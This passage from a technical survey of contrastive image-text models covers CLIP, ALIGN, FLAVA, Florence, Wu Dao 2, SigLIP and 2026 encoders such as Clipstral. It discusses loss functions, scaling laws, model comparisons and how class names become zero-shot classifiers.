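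Radford and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of text that accompanies images on the web. A picture of a scooter might appear with "my new ride", "€400, hardly used" or the name of a street. A captioning model has to spread its predictions over all these wordings, whereas a contrastive model only has to pick the text in the batch that fits best.

The comparison measured how fast zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose, so it doesn't show that caption prediction teaches a model less in general. Zhai and colleagues list later models that learned successfully by generating text, including GIT and SimVLM, and CoCa, which combines a caption generator with the contrastive loss. FLAVA also added to the contrastive loss by training the model to fill in hidden parts of images and texts. Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIMP* that SigLIP 2, a later dual encoder, adds captioning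 to its training, along with objectives that use images alone.

### False negatives and Florence's UniCL loss

For each image, the contrastive loss treats every text in the batch except the image's own as wrong. Some of these texts also fit the image, and researchers call them false negatives. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a batch with several pictures of stop signs, where each caption would fit the other pictures too. False negatives are more common in large batches. If one text in 10,000 fits a given image, a batch of 32,768 will contain about three such texts. To reduce false negatives, Jia and colleagues cut their batch from 16,384 pairs to 2,048 when they fine-tuned ALIGN on two small captioned datasets.

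Exact repeats, such as the 350 million pairs in Florence's corpus that share a text with another image, are the easiest false negatives to find. Yuan and colleagues gave identical texts the same label and used a loss called UniCL, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space*, had designed for training on ordinary labelled images and web pairs together. For image *i*, let *P*(*i*) be the set of pairs in the batch with the same label, including pair *i* itself, and let |*P*(*i*)| be their number. The loss for that image is

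−(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₖ log [ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where *k* runs over *P*(*i*) and *j* over the whole batch. The loss for each text has the same form, with images and texts exchanged. UniCL thus averages over all the correct matches instead of counting only one. If every label is unique, *P*(*i*) contains only *i* and the formula reduces to CLIP's.

UniCL's loss trains the encoders the same way as CLIP's when texts are exact repeats. Suppose two scooter pictures in a batch both have the text "electric scooter". The text encoder gives both copies the same embedding, so the model assigns them equal probabilities for each picture. UniCL averages the logarithms of these two probabilities, which gives the same value as the single logarithm in CLIP's loss. In the other direction, CLIP's loss counts one picture as correct for the first copy and the other picture for the second, while UniCL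 gives both pictures half the weight for each copy. The totals over the two copies are the same. The figure of 350 million therefore overstates the harm that repeated texts do under CLIP's loss.

The two losses differ when texts with the same label have different wording. This happened in Florence's training because short texts were put into randomly chosen templates. One picture of a scooter might be paired with "A photo of the scooter" and another with "A cropped photo of scooter". CLIP's loss would push the first picture away from the second text, whereas UniCL pulls them together. The same thing happens with labelled datasets when images share a class name but the templates vary. Yang and colleagues report average gains of up to 9.2 points in zero-shot accuracy over ordinary contrastive training, though some of this may come from the labelled images that UniCL lets a model use.

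Florence's labels don't help with texts that mean the same but were written differently, such as "stop sign at dusk" and "red stop sign by the road". In *FALCON*, Kim, Shim and Lee (2025) show that such cases become a bigger problem when developers fill a batch with similar pairs to make the task harder, because the most similar texts are also the most likely to be correct matches. Some developers use an already trained model to detect these false negatives, but it often gives low scores to correct matches between complicated images and texts. With a badly chosen threshold, up to 60% of the supposed mismatches were false negatives. Kim and colleagues instead train a small network to choose how similar the other pairs in a batch should be, and they report better results with three kinds of model, including SigLIP 2. Their main comparison used the small, hand-captioned MS-COCO, so it is limited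 evidence of how much the method would help on web data.

### SigLIP's pairwise sigmoid loss

Zhai and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pair in the table. Let *z*ᵢⱼ be 1 if image *i* and text *j* belong together and −1 if they do not. With *t* for the scale and *b* for a learned number called the bias, the SigLIP loss is

*L* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log [ 1 + exp(−*z*ᵢⱼ(*t s*ᵢⱼ + *b*)) ]

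The model uses the sigmoid function to compute the probability that a pair matches, 1/(1 + exp(−(*t s*ᵢⱼ + *b*))). The loss is small when this probability is high for matched pairs and low for all others.

The bias is needed because mismatched pairs vastly outnumber matched ones. In the earlier example, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 and a batch of 32,768, a scale of 10 and no bias would give a loss of about 70,000 per image, nearly all of it from mismatched pairs. The first training steps would then mostly teach the model to classify pairs as mismatched. SigLIP starts with a bias of −10, which reduces the loss in the example to about 18. In a small test, the model reached 63.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with this starting bias and 62.0% without a bias.

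The main advantage of the sigmoid loss is computational. A softmax needs the sum over a whole row or column to produce a probability, so the chips that share a batch have to collect all the embeddings, and a straightforward program stores the whole table. In the sigmoid loss, each pair contributes its own term, so the table can be computed in blocks. If three chips hold four pairs each, every chip can compute a 4 by 4 table, pass its texts to the next chip, and repeat until every image has been compared with every text. The number of comparisons stays the same, but memory use falls sharply because no chip stores the full 12 by 12 table. On four of Google's TPU-v4 chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with the softmax.

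This memory saving made it possible to train with a batch of a million pairs, but the results confirmed that batches this large are unnecessary. The sigmoid loss clearly outperformed the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed at larger sizes. With both encoders trained on English web data, the sigmoid loss performed best at 32,000 pairs, where it was slightly better than the softmax loss at the softmax's own best batch size. The sigmoid loss was also more robust to deliberate corruption of images, texts or pairings.

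Zhai and colleagues also tested which mismatched pairs matter. Training on only the hardest ones almost preserved accuracy, while training on only the easiest failed completely. Most of the useful information therefore comes from near misses, which also include the false negatives. The sigmoid loss doesn't remove false negatives, and it handles exact repeats worse than the softmax loss does. If two images share a text, the sigmoid loss labels each image as both matching and not matching that text, so the model can do no better than predict a probability of one half.

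The change has little effect on how people use the trained model. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP's users typically still apply a softmax over the candidate classes. The bias is the same for every class, so it cancels out in the softmax.

### Scaling laws

Radford and colleagues trained five CLIP models with ResNet image encoders, the largest using 44 times as much computation as the smallest. They averaged each model's zero-shot error over 39 evaluations on 36 datasets. On a log-log plot, average error fell in a nearly straight line as computation increased. Error on individual datasets changed much less regularly, so the trend does not reliably predict performance on a particular task.

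A straight line on such a plot corresponds to a power law, *E* = β*C*^α, where *E* is the error, *C* is the computation used in training, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. A more negative α means faster improvement. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, estimated α using public data and code. They trained Vision Transformer models of several sizes on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION. Training runs ranged from 3 to 34 billion examples, counting repeats. They also fitted the law to OpenAI's released models.

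| Test | α, OpenAI's models | α, models trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Variants of ImageNet with unusual images | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Image retrieval on MS-COCO | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Image retrieval on Flickr30K | −0.10 | −0.19 |

On ImageNet, ten times the computation would cut the error by about 31% for OpenAI's models and 22% for models trained on LAION. Halving the error would take about 76 times the computation for OpenAI's models and 545 times for the LAION models. In retrieval, the LAION models improve faster with added computation. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explains these differences, since the networks were the same and the training methods were similar. They used batches of up to 88,000 pairs, but changing the batch size moved results by only 0.2 to 0.5%. Their explanation is consistent with the DataComp and MetaCLIP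 experiments, in which changing only the data shifted accuracy by several points. But the trend for OpenAI's models is uncertain because it is based on only three models.

Their results also show that model size, data and training time have to grow together. Increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs did not improve smaller models trained on 3 or 13 billion examples, but clearly improved those trained on 34 billion. Extending training from 13 to 34 billion examples barely improved a larger model trained on 400 million pairs, because there was no new data left.

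A scaling law holds only for the data and methods behind it. Cherti and colleagues predicted 81.9% accuracy on ImageNet for a model larger than any they had trained, after 68 billion training examples. Within a year, Zhai and colleagues reached 83.2% with a much smaller image encoder and about 45 billion examples. They used different data, the sigmoid loss and higher-resolution images, none of which the law takes into account.

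### When a larger text encoder hurts

Scaling laws usually treat a dual encoder as a single model and don't address how to divide parameters between the image and text encoders. Early work gave some evidence that the image encoder matters more for classification. Radford and colleagues widened CLIP's text encoder as the ResNets grew but never deepened it, because accuracy depended less on its size. Jia and colleagues found that ALIGN's largest image encoder, paired with a very small text encoder, classified ImageNet images more accurately than the next largest image encoder paired with a large text encoder. For retrieval, the two encoders mattered equally.

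In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (September 2026), Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero varied the sizes of the image and text encoders independently. They combined five image encoders of 10 to 352 million parameters with six text encoders of 3 to 145 million. They trained all 30 combinations from scratch with CLIP's loss, once on 2.9 million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions and once on 10.9 million from its larger version, and compared average scores on 30 zero-shot tasks.

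For most image encoders, the score rose with the size of the text encoder, peaked and then fell. Only the largest image encoder showed no decline. On the larger dataset, an image encoder with 86 million parameters did best with a text encoder of 37 million. Using a text encoder of 145 million instead lowered the score by 0.8 points on average over three runs, the smallest decline observed. The standard combination of an 86-million-parameter image encoder and a 63-million-parameter text encoder scored 37.7%, while a combination of 50 and 18 million reached 37.9% with 55% fewer parameters.

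Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. Larger text encoders lowered the loss on the training pairs but raised it on pairs from other datasets. The usual remedy is weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. Raising weight decay from 0.5 to 1.0 for the text encoder alone improved the score of the model with an 86-million-parameter image encoder and a 145-million-parameter text encoder by 2.3 points to 39.3%, above the best result for that image encoder under normal training. Raising it for both encoders gave 38.5%, and raising it only for the image encoder lowered the score. Raising the text encoder's weight decay to 1.0 improved all four combinations that had declined, by 1.7 to 2.7 points, but a value of 1.5 made training collapse.

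Linear-probe accuracy showed no such decline. A larger text encoder spread the image embeddings more evenly, which helps a linear classifier separate them, but it also left images further from their own texts. Zero-shot classification depends on that distance. A linear probe uses only the image encoder, so a developer who tests a new design with linear probes alone could miss the problem.

The finding may not carry over to models trained on the whole web. The larger dataset has about 1/37 as many pairs as CLIP's, so the text encoder is trained on far less varied language, and Char and colleagues say that the decline could shrink or disappear with more data. Consistent with this, larger text encoders continued to improve ALIGN's zero-shot retrieval, which also depends on the match between images and texts, when it was trained on 1.8 billion pairs.

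## Choosing among CLIP, ALIGN, FLAVA, Florence, Wu Dao 2 and their successors

All five 2021 models use contrastive training, but their developers added different things to it and released different parts of the result. The table describes the best version of each model, with sizes in millions of parameters.

| | CLIP | ALIGN | FLAVA | Florence | Wu Dao 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Google | Facebook | Microsoft | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
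| Date | Early 2021 | Early 2021 | Late 2021 | Late 2021 | June 2021 |
| Image encoder | Vision Transformer, about 300M | EfficientNet-L2, 480M | Vision Transformer, about 86M | CoSwin-H, 637M | Varies by sub-model |
| Text encoder | Transformer | BERT-Large | Same design as its image encoder | Transformer, 256M | Varies by sub-model |
| Image-text pairs | 400 million | 1.8 billion | 70 million | 900 million | Varies by sub-model |
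| Objective | Contrastive | Contrastive | Contrastive, matching and masking | Contrastive (UniCL) | Contrastive in one sub-model |
| Weights released | Yes | No | Yes | No | Varies by sub-model |
| Data | Private | Private | Public sources | Private | 5 million pairs public |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.2% | 76.4% | (75.5% with a linear probe) | 83.7% | No comparable score |
| Other uses | Retrieval | Retrieval, including queries that combine image and text | Language tasks, questions about images | Detection, questions about images, video | Varies by sub-model |

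Florence's seven-point lead has several possible causes. It has the largest image encoder of the five, was trained on more than twice as many image-text pairs as CLIP, and takes images 384 pixels wide, compared with 336 for CLIP and 289 for ALIGN.

### CLIP and ALIGN

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight versions of CLIP, five with ResNet image encoders and three with Vision Transformers. They published code and weights, so anyone could run the model or build on it. Publishing them probably did more for CLIP's later influence than its accuracy, which ALIGN matched.

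Google trained ALIGN on 1,024 TPU cores for 1.2 million steps of 16,384 pairs, or about 20 billion examples counting repeats, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP. The two models perform almost equally on ImageNet but differ in retrieval. The next table gives the percentage of zero-shot searches whose first result was correct, on two sets of photographs with human-written captions. The FLAVA figures come from Singh and colleagues, and the rest come from Yuan and colleagues at Microsoft.

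| Search | CLIP | ALIGN | Florence | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, caption for an image | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 67.7 |
| Flickr30K, image for a caption | 68.7 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 65.2 |
| MS-COCO, caption for an image | 58.4 | 58.6 | 64.7 | 42.7 |
| MS-COCO, image for a caption | 37.8 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 38.4 |

ALIGN is no better than CLIP at finding the caption for an image, but it is seven or eight points better at finding the image for a caption, which is how most people use picture search. FLAVA's MS-COCO scores are slightly inflated because its training corpus includes MS-COCO captions.

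Dual encoders suit retrieval because an image's embedding does not depend on the query. With a million photographs and 1,000 queries, a dual encoder processes each photograph and each query once, for a total of about a million runs. A model that processes image and text together needs a billion runs, one for each combination. Jia and colleagues considered such models impractical for real search systems for this reason, and ALIGN was also more accurate than they were.

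ALIGN is weaker at comparing texts with each other. Its similarity scores for pairs of captions had a correlation of 0.729 with human ratings, slightly below the 0.744 of VSE++, an older and much smaller system. Jia and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training objective, which compares images with texts but never texts with texts. A text model is probably a better choice for finding near-duplicate captions.

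Labelled examples still improve accuracy a lot. Fine-tuning the whole image encoder on ImageNet's labels raised ALIGN's accuracy from 76.4% to 88.6% and Florence's from 83.7% to 90.1%.

### FLAVA's third encoder

A dual encoder compresses an image into one embedding without access to the text it will be compared with. For a question such as "Is the scooter to the left of the bicycle?", the embedding may no longer contain the detail needed to answer. Singh and colleagues therefore gave FLAVA a third network, the multimodal encoder. It receives the image encoder's output for every patch, the text encoder's output for every token, and one extra vector. Its layers combine information from all of these, so a patch can influence how the network represents a word, and a word can influence how it represents a patch. The output for the extra vector summarises the image and text together, and developers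 train a small classifier on it for each task.

FLAVA has five training objectives:

| Objective | Training input | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | Image-text pairs | Which image and text belong together, from their separate embeddings |
| Image-text matching | Matched and mismatched pairs | Whether the two match, from the multimodal encoder's summary |
| Masked multimodal modelling | Pairs with parts hidden | The hidden patches and words, using both image and text |
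| Masked image modelling | Images alone | The hidden patches |
| Masked language modelling | Texts alone | The hidden words |

Image-text matching overlaps with the contrastive loss, but the multimodal encoder can compare individual patches with individual words before predicting whether the image and text match. The masked objectives hide rectangular blocks of patches or 15% of the text tokens. A separate network, trained beforehand, assigns each patch an entry from a fixed visual codebook. FLAVA predicts the entry for each hidden patch rather than its pixels, much as it predicts a missing word from a vocabulary.

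Facebook's team started FLAVA's image encoder from weights trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels or text, and first trained the text encoder on news and books. Training then alternated between batches of images, texts and image-text pairs. Skipping the separate first stage lowered the overall average score from 75.9 to 73.7.

Singh and colleagues tested FLAVA on 22 vision tasks, eight language tasks and five tasks that combine images and text. They also trained a CLIP model on FLAVA's 70 million pairs, with an image encoder of the same size. The table gives average scores, and its last row weights the three groups equally.

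| Tasks | CLIP, FLAVA's pairs | FLAVA, contrastive loss only | Full FLAVA | OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 76.1 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Language | 46.4 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 50.5 |
| Image and text | 62.0 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Overall | 61.5 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 66.8 |

Full FLAVA beats CLIP by 14.3 points overall on the same image-text pairs, but a version trained with only the contrastive loss, without masking or matching, already leads by 8.5 points. This version has a wider text encoder than CLIP. It also sends gradients from the loss to every processor that shares a batch, whereas the CLIP code used for comparison sends them only to the embeddings on the local processor. That change alone added about 1.7 points.

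On vision tasks, the extra objectives and the extra data together add only 0.3 points. Most of FLAVA's advantage is in language tasks, which CLIP's text encoder was not designed for. The third encoder helps most clearly on Hateful Memes, where the offence often depends on the picture and the words together. The contrastive-only version scored 55.6. Adding the matching loss and the masked multimodal loss raised this to 70.7, and the full model reached 76.1. For image classification alone, these results give little reason to prefer FLAVA's design.

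### Masking with more data

FLAVA's corpus was too small to show whether masking would help a model trained on as many pairs as CLIP or ALIGN. Weers, Shankar and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale* (2023). They gave CLIP a decoder that reconstructs hidden parts of paired images and texts, and trained the model with 11.3 million pairs and then with 1.4 billion. The image encoder was the same type and size as FLAVA's.

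| Training pairs | Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 million | CLIP | 29.7% | 52.6% |
| 11.3 million | CLIP with masking | 33.8% | 58.9% |
| 11.3 million, max pooling | CLIP | 33.1% | 62.3% |
| 11.3 million, max pooling | CLIP with masking | 35.2% | 63.2% |
| 1.4 billion, max pooling | CLIP | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| 1.4 billion, max pooling | CLIP with masking | 60.9% | 76.6% |

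Pooling condenses the outputs for all patches into one embedding. Max pooling keeps the largest value at each position across patches, and this small change improved plain CLIP's linear probe results more than masking did. With the larger corpus, masking reduced accuracy. Weers and colleagues suggest that the network used some of its capacity to predict patches irrelevant to the image's meaning, and that a bigger network might suffer less.

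Masking still helped with questions about where objects are. On CLEVR, which asks about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, masking raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.9% with the larger corpus. On two sets of questions about ordinary photographs, the gain was less than a percentage point.

The experiment by Weers and colleagues weakens Singh and colleagues' expectation that FLAVA would improve greatly with more data, at least for classification. It is not conclusive for FLAVA itself, because it left out training on images alone and texts alone, and because FLAVA's 70 million pairs fall between its two corpora in size. SigLIP 2 still uses image-only objectives, in a different form.

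### Florence's adapters

Microsoft trained Florence's dual encoder for 10 days on 512 A100 GPUs. Its image encoder, CoSwin, produces features at several scales, from small patches to large regions. It also compares patches only within local windows, so computation grows in proportion to image size. In an ordinary Vision Transformer, doubling the number of patches quadruples the number of comparisons. CoSwin's multi-scale features and local windows help it find small objects in large images.

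The detection adapter, Dynamic Head, takes the features from all scales and uses attention to weight first the scales, then the positions in the image, and then the channels, which are the separate numbers that describe each position. Applying attention to all three at once would take far more computation. Yuan and colleagues trained the adapter on nearly 9 million images with 33 million boxes in 25,190 categories, with some of the boxes drawn by a program. This took another seven days on 128 processors. After further training on MS-COCO, Florence reached a mean average precision of 62.4 in detection, against 61.3 for the best earlier system. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects, names them correctly and places the boxes closely.

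Florence can also detect objects by class name alone. The team froze the image encoder and trained the adapter to draw boxes around objects of any kind. The dual encoder then classified the contents of each box. The team compared this method on 11 test sets with an earlier detector that had trained on examples from each. The table shows four of the 11.

| Objects | Florence, zero-shot | Earlier detector, five-example training | Earlier detector, full training set |
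|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 68.9 | 47.5 | 85.9 |
| Potholes | 53.3 | 10.8 | 61.8 |
| Blood cells | 15.3 | 40.6 | 62.6 |
| Chess pieces | 13.4 | 57.3 | 80.7 |

Florence beat the five-example detector on seven of the 11 sets. It did badly where the classes were specialised, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to concepts that the training data may not cover.

Florence answers questions about images through an adapter called METER, which keeps Florence's image encoder but replaces the text encoder with RoBERTa, an existing language model. Further layers let the image and text features influence each other, as in FLAVA's multimodal encoder. The adapter's training also uses two of FLAVA's ideas, image-text matching and predicting hidden words, on 14 million images with 20 million captions. Florence reached 80.2% on the VQA benchmark, while FLAVA, which has a much smaller image encoder, reached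 72.8%. But the adapter chooses from a list of 3,129 answers, so Florence again relies on a fixed label set for this task.

The video adapter changes the image encoder itself. The encoder's first layer normally converts a flat patch into a vector, but with the adapter it converts a short stack of patches from successive frames. To preserve what the encoder had learned, the team copied the old weights for each frame and divided them by the number of frames, so a stack of identical frames produces the same output as the still image did. After training on labelled clips, Florence recognised 86.5% of actions in the Kinetics-400 benchmark, 1.1 points above the previous best.

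Florence did well at finding videos from a description without training on video. Its first result was right for 37.6% of descriptions, compared with 26.0% for a smaller CLIP model and 18.7% for the best listed system trained on video. Yuan and colleagues think the video collections of the time were less rich and varied than image-text pairs from the web.

Microsoft trained the adapters separately, and fine-tuning for a task can also change the image encoder. A developer who wanted the best results in detection, question answering and video would therefore have to run three large models derived from the same original.

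### What Wu Dao 2 was

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2 as a project with 1.75 trillion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as Florence. These parameters belong to a mixture of experts, a network in which a routing step selects only a few of many alternative blocks for each input. Such a model needs far less computation than its total size suggests. For example, if a layer had 100 equal experts and used two of them for each word, 98% of its expert parameters would go unused for a given word.

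Wu Dao 2 also consisted of several sub-models. The one comparable to CLIP and ALIGN is BriVL, also called WenLan, which learned to match images and texts with a contrastive loss. The 1.75 trillion figure is not a measure of BriVL's size.

The Academy's claims of leading results on nine benchmarks also need to be separated by sub-model, since a score from one sub-model is not evidence about another. The comparisons from 2021 do not show how BriVL ranks against the other models. Yuan and colleagues name Wu Dao 2 beside CLIP and ALIGN as an earlier foundation model, but they cite only a demonstration website for it and do not include it in any of their results tables. Singh and colleagues also leave it out of their comparison. In practice, Wu Dao 2 is of historical interest, and a developer who needs Chinese or other languages has better-documented options.

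### Dual encoders in 2026

The French company Mistral released the newest of these options, Clipstral, on 30 November 2026. Mistral compared it with 14 other open-weight encoders on 37 benchmarks and ran each model at its best resolution. Of the models with up to 4 billion parameters, the five below had the highest average accuracy in image classification. Meta makes Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2, and Google makes SigLIP 2.

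| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy, image classification |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, size G | 2.42 billion | 81.6% |
| Clipstral | 1.24 billion | 79.2% |
| MetaCLIP 2, size bigG | 3.63 billion | 79.1% |
| Perception Encoder, size L | 0.67 billion | 78.8% |
| SigLIP 2, size g | 1.87 billion | 78.4% |

Mistral chose the benchmarks and ran the tests, so the 0.8-point gap between the last four models should not decide the choice among them. The order also depends on the tasks. Chuang and colleagues, who tested other versions of the models, found SigLIP 2 ahead of MetaCLIP 2 on ImageNet. The largest Perception Encoder has a clearer lead, and the smaller one is nearly as accurate as Clipstral with about half the parameters. For ordinary classification with English class names, Perception Encoder is the natural first model to try.

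Clipstral's main strength is retrieval. It ranked the right image or caption first in 80.2% of searches on average, while no other model with up to 4 billion parameters passed 77.5%. In video retrieval it scored 64.0%, and the next best model scored 61.9%. It accepts texts of any length in many languages, whereas most open encoders stop at 32 to 77 tokens and support only English. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) also reports that the model's accuracy holds at resolutions from 224 to 1,036 pixels. These properties matter much more for searching an archive of mixed photographs and videos with long descriptions than for sorting product photographs into twenty categories.

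A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to run. Of Clipstral's 1.24 billion parameters, 783 million are in the text encoder, 409 million in the image encoder and 50 million in a part used for video. A classifier with fixed class names runs the text encoder only once, to embed the names, and then runs only the image encoder on each picture. Resolution can matter more than the size of either encoder. An encoder with patches of 14 by 14 pixels divides a 224-pixel square into 256 patches and a 1,036-pixel square into 5,476, so each larger picture takes at least 21 times as much computation.

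MetaCLIP 2 is a good choice when the subject is poorly covered in English, or when a developer needs to know why an image-text pair is in the training data. SigLIP 2 is a strong alternative for mainly English use, and many recent experiments include it, so new results are easier to compare.

OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP's training code with a collection of trained models. Its main attraction is that outsiders can inspect or replace almost everything, including the data. The model trained on DataComp-1B reaches 79.2% on ImageNet. This is not comparable to Clipstral's 79.2%, which is an average over many tasks, and Mistral's chart does not include OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP suits researchers studying how data affects a model and organisations that want to train their own.

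A model's licence can rule it out regardless of its accuracy. "Open-weight" means only that people can download the weights, and the licence may still forbid commercial use. Mistral's page for Clipstral lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. For other models, the relevant licence is the one attached to the specific weights, since the code may have a different one. Embeddings Benchmark's *Image-text Model*, an online catalogue, lists the licence, size and release date of many such models side by side.

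### When another kind of model is better

A self-supervised encoder, such as Meta's DINOv3, learns from images alone. It has no text encoder, so it cannot classify images by class name, and a developer has to train a classifier on its embeddings with labelled examples. However, its training does not favour discarding details that captions leave out, such as an object's exact position.

Weers and colleagues trained one encoder on images alone, by hiding patches, and another with CLIP's method, both using the same 11.3 million image-caption pairs. With linear probes, the image-only encoder located shapes in simple drawings with 79.9% accuracy, against 61.3% for the CLIP-style encoder, and read digits in photographs of house numbers with 71.9%, against 52.5%. It did worse at identifying cat and dog breeds, with 37.4% against 69.7%. This may be because captions often name a breed but rarely say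 where the animal is in the frame. These models are small and dated, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their size.

Newer evidence suggests that an encoder doesn't need training on text, even when it supplies images to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of encoders and language models. With the same language model, the self-supervised DINOv2 came 109th and two MetaCLIP 2 encoders came 107th and 110th, with less than 0.1 points separating the three. A self-supervised encoder is therefore worth testing for measuring, outlining or locating things if labelled examples are available. If the classes are fixed and each has hundreds of labelled images, a supervised network may do better still, as EVA-02 does on ImageNet.

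Generative multimodal models, which take images and instructions and answer in words, are better when the user cannot list the possible answers in advance. A dual encoder can sort photographs of damaged scooters into "broken light" and "flat tyre", but it cannot describe any other damage. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* found that GPT-6 Astra and similar systems increasingly match reference results on interpretation tasks, which favours them for such work. Generative models are also worth trying for small details in large pictures, because all the dual encoders and similar models that Csákány tested on this scored within 10 points of chance when given the full image.

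The distinction between the two kinds of model is blurring. Qwen3-VL-Embedding is one of Alibaba's generative models adapted to produce embeddings, so it can search an archive as a dual encoder does. In Mistral's tests, the 2.13-billion-parameter version beat Clipstral in video classification, by 57.8% to 57.0%, and the 8.14-billion-parameter version beat it in retrieval. The extra computation of a large generative model hardly matters for a few hundred difficult images, but for a hundred million, a dual encoder can make the first selection and pass only the doubtful cases to a larger model.

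## Turning class names into a classifier

A trained dual encoder can compare any picture with any text, but it becomes a classifier only when a user supplies the classes. The choice of categories and their wording can shift accuracy by several points without any change to the model. Labelled examples can raise accuracy much more, though mostly for classes the model can already recognize to some extent.

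### From names to probabilities

Suppose that a city wants to sort street photographs by vehicle. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a name for every class, such as "electric scooter", "moped" and "bicycle".
2. Put each name into one or more prompt templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name, such as "A photo of a {label}."
3. Run the text encoder on every sentence. If a class has several sentences, average their embeddings and rescale the average to length 1, so that each class ends up with one embedding.
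4. Run the image encoder on the photograph and compute its cosine similarity with each class embedding.
5. Multiply the similarities by the model's learned scale and apply the softmax.

The last step uses the same softmax as CLIP's training loss, with the classes in place of the texts in a batch. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives CLIP's learned temperature as 0.01, so the scale is 100.

The class embeddings play the same role as the rows of weights in a supervised classifier's last layer, so the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. The remaining differences are small. Every row has length 1, and no class has a constant added to its score. Encoding ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 80 templates takes 80,000 runs of the text encoder, but the resulting weights can be reused for any number of images.

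### Wording the classes

On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by putting each class name into "A photo of a {label}." instead of using it alone. They attribute this to the training data, in which the text beside an image is rarely a single word. Averaging 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Together, the two methods added almost 5 points on average over 36 datasets, about as much as quadrupling the computation.

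A template can also clarify an ambiguous name. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the text encoder could equally represent it as an athlete. Writing "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." helps. ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a bird and the crane that is a construction machine. If a user names both "crane", the two classes get identical embeddings and therefore the same score on every image. Averaging over templates doesn't fix this, because each template still uses the same word for both classes.

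Other effects of wording are harder to predict. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, by more than 5 points. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports a gain of 2.3 points on the ObjectNet test set from using ObjectNet's own class names instead of ImageNet's. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday postures, found SigLIP more sensitive to phrasing than OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2 because its scores for competing classes are closer together. Choosing between wordings therefore requires some labelled pictures, so a carefully tuned "zero-shot" classifier is not entirely free of labels.

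### Pictures that fit none of the classes

The softmax shares out a total probability of 1 among the classes on offer, so one of them always wins. Suppose that a photograph has similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19 with three classes. At a scale of 100, the first class gets

exp(22) / (exp(22) + exp(20) + exp(19)) = 0.84

or 84%, even if the photograph shows a park bench. Only the differences count: lower all three similarities by 0.10 and the answer is still 84%. Where the classes describe people, a forced label can be demeaning as well as wrong.

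There is little reason to expect that adding a class called "none of these" will let the classifier reject images that fit none of its other classes. The text encoder turns the phrase into one fixed point that doesn't depend on the other classes, and there is no particular reason for a picture of an unlisted object, such as a bench, to lie near it. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) did not test that phrase, but it tested ViLD, an object detector that has a "background" class. When the right names were missing from its list, ViLD still produced 300 wrong detections per image, counting even the least confident, as many as a detector with no such class.

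In their main experiment, Miller and colleagues ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through six classifiers, first with all 1,000 class names and then with each image's correct name removed, so that every answer in the second run had to be wrong. They tried to catch these wrong answers with a confidence threshold, below which the model gives no answer, and with decoy classes made of random strings such as "braxl". The table compares using 2,500 decoys with using a threshold that keeps 95% of a model's correct answers. The threshold columns are calculated from the precision reported for each model's better confidence measure.

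| Model | Caught by threshold | Accuracy lost | Caught by decoys | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31% | 3.1 points | 30% | 4.8 points |
| ALIGN | 33% | 3.3 points | 25% | 4.0 points |
| SigLIP | 34% | 3.8 points | 48% | 6.7 points |
| ImageBind | 43% | 3.8 points | 54% | 8.4 points |

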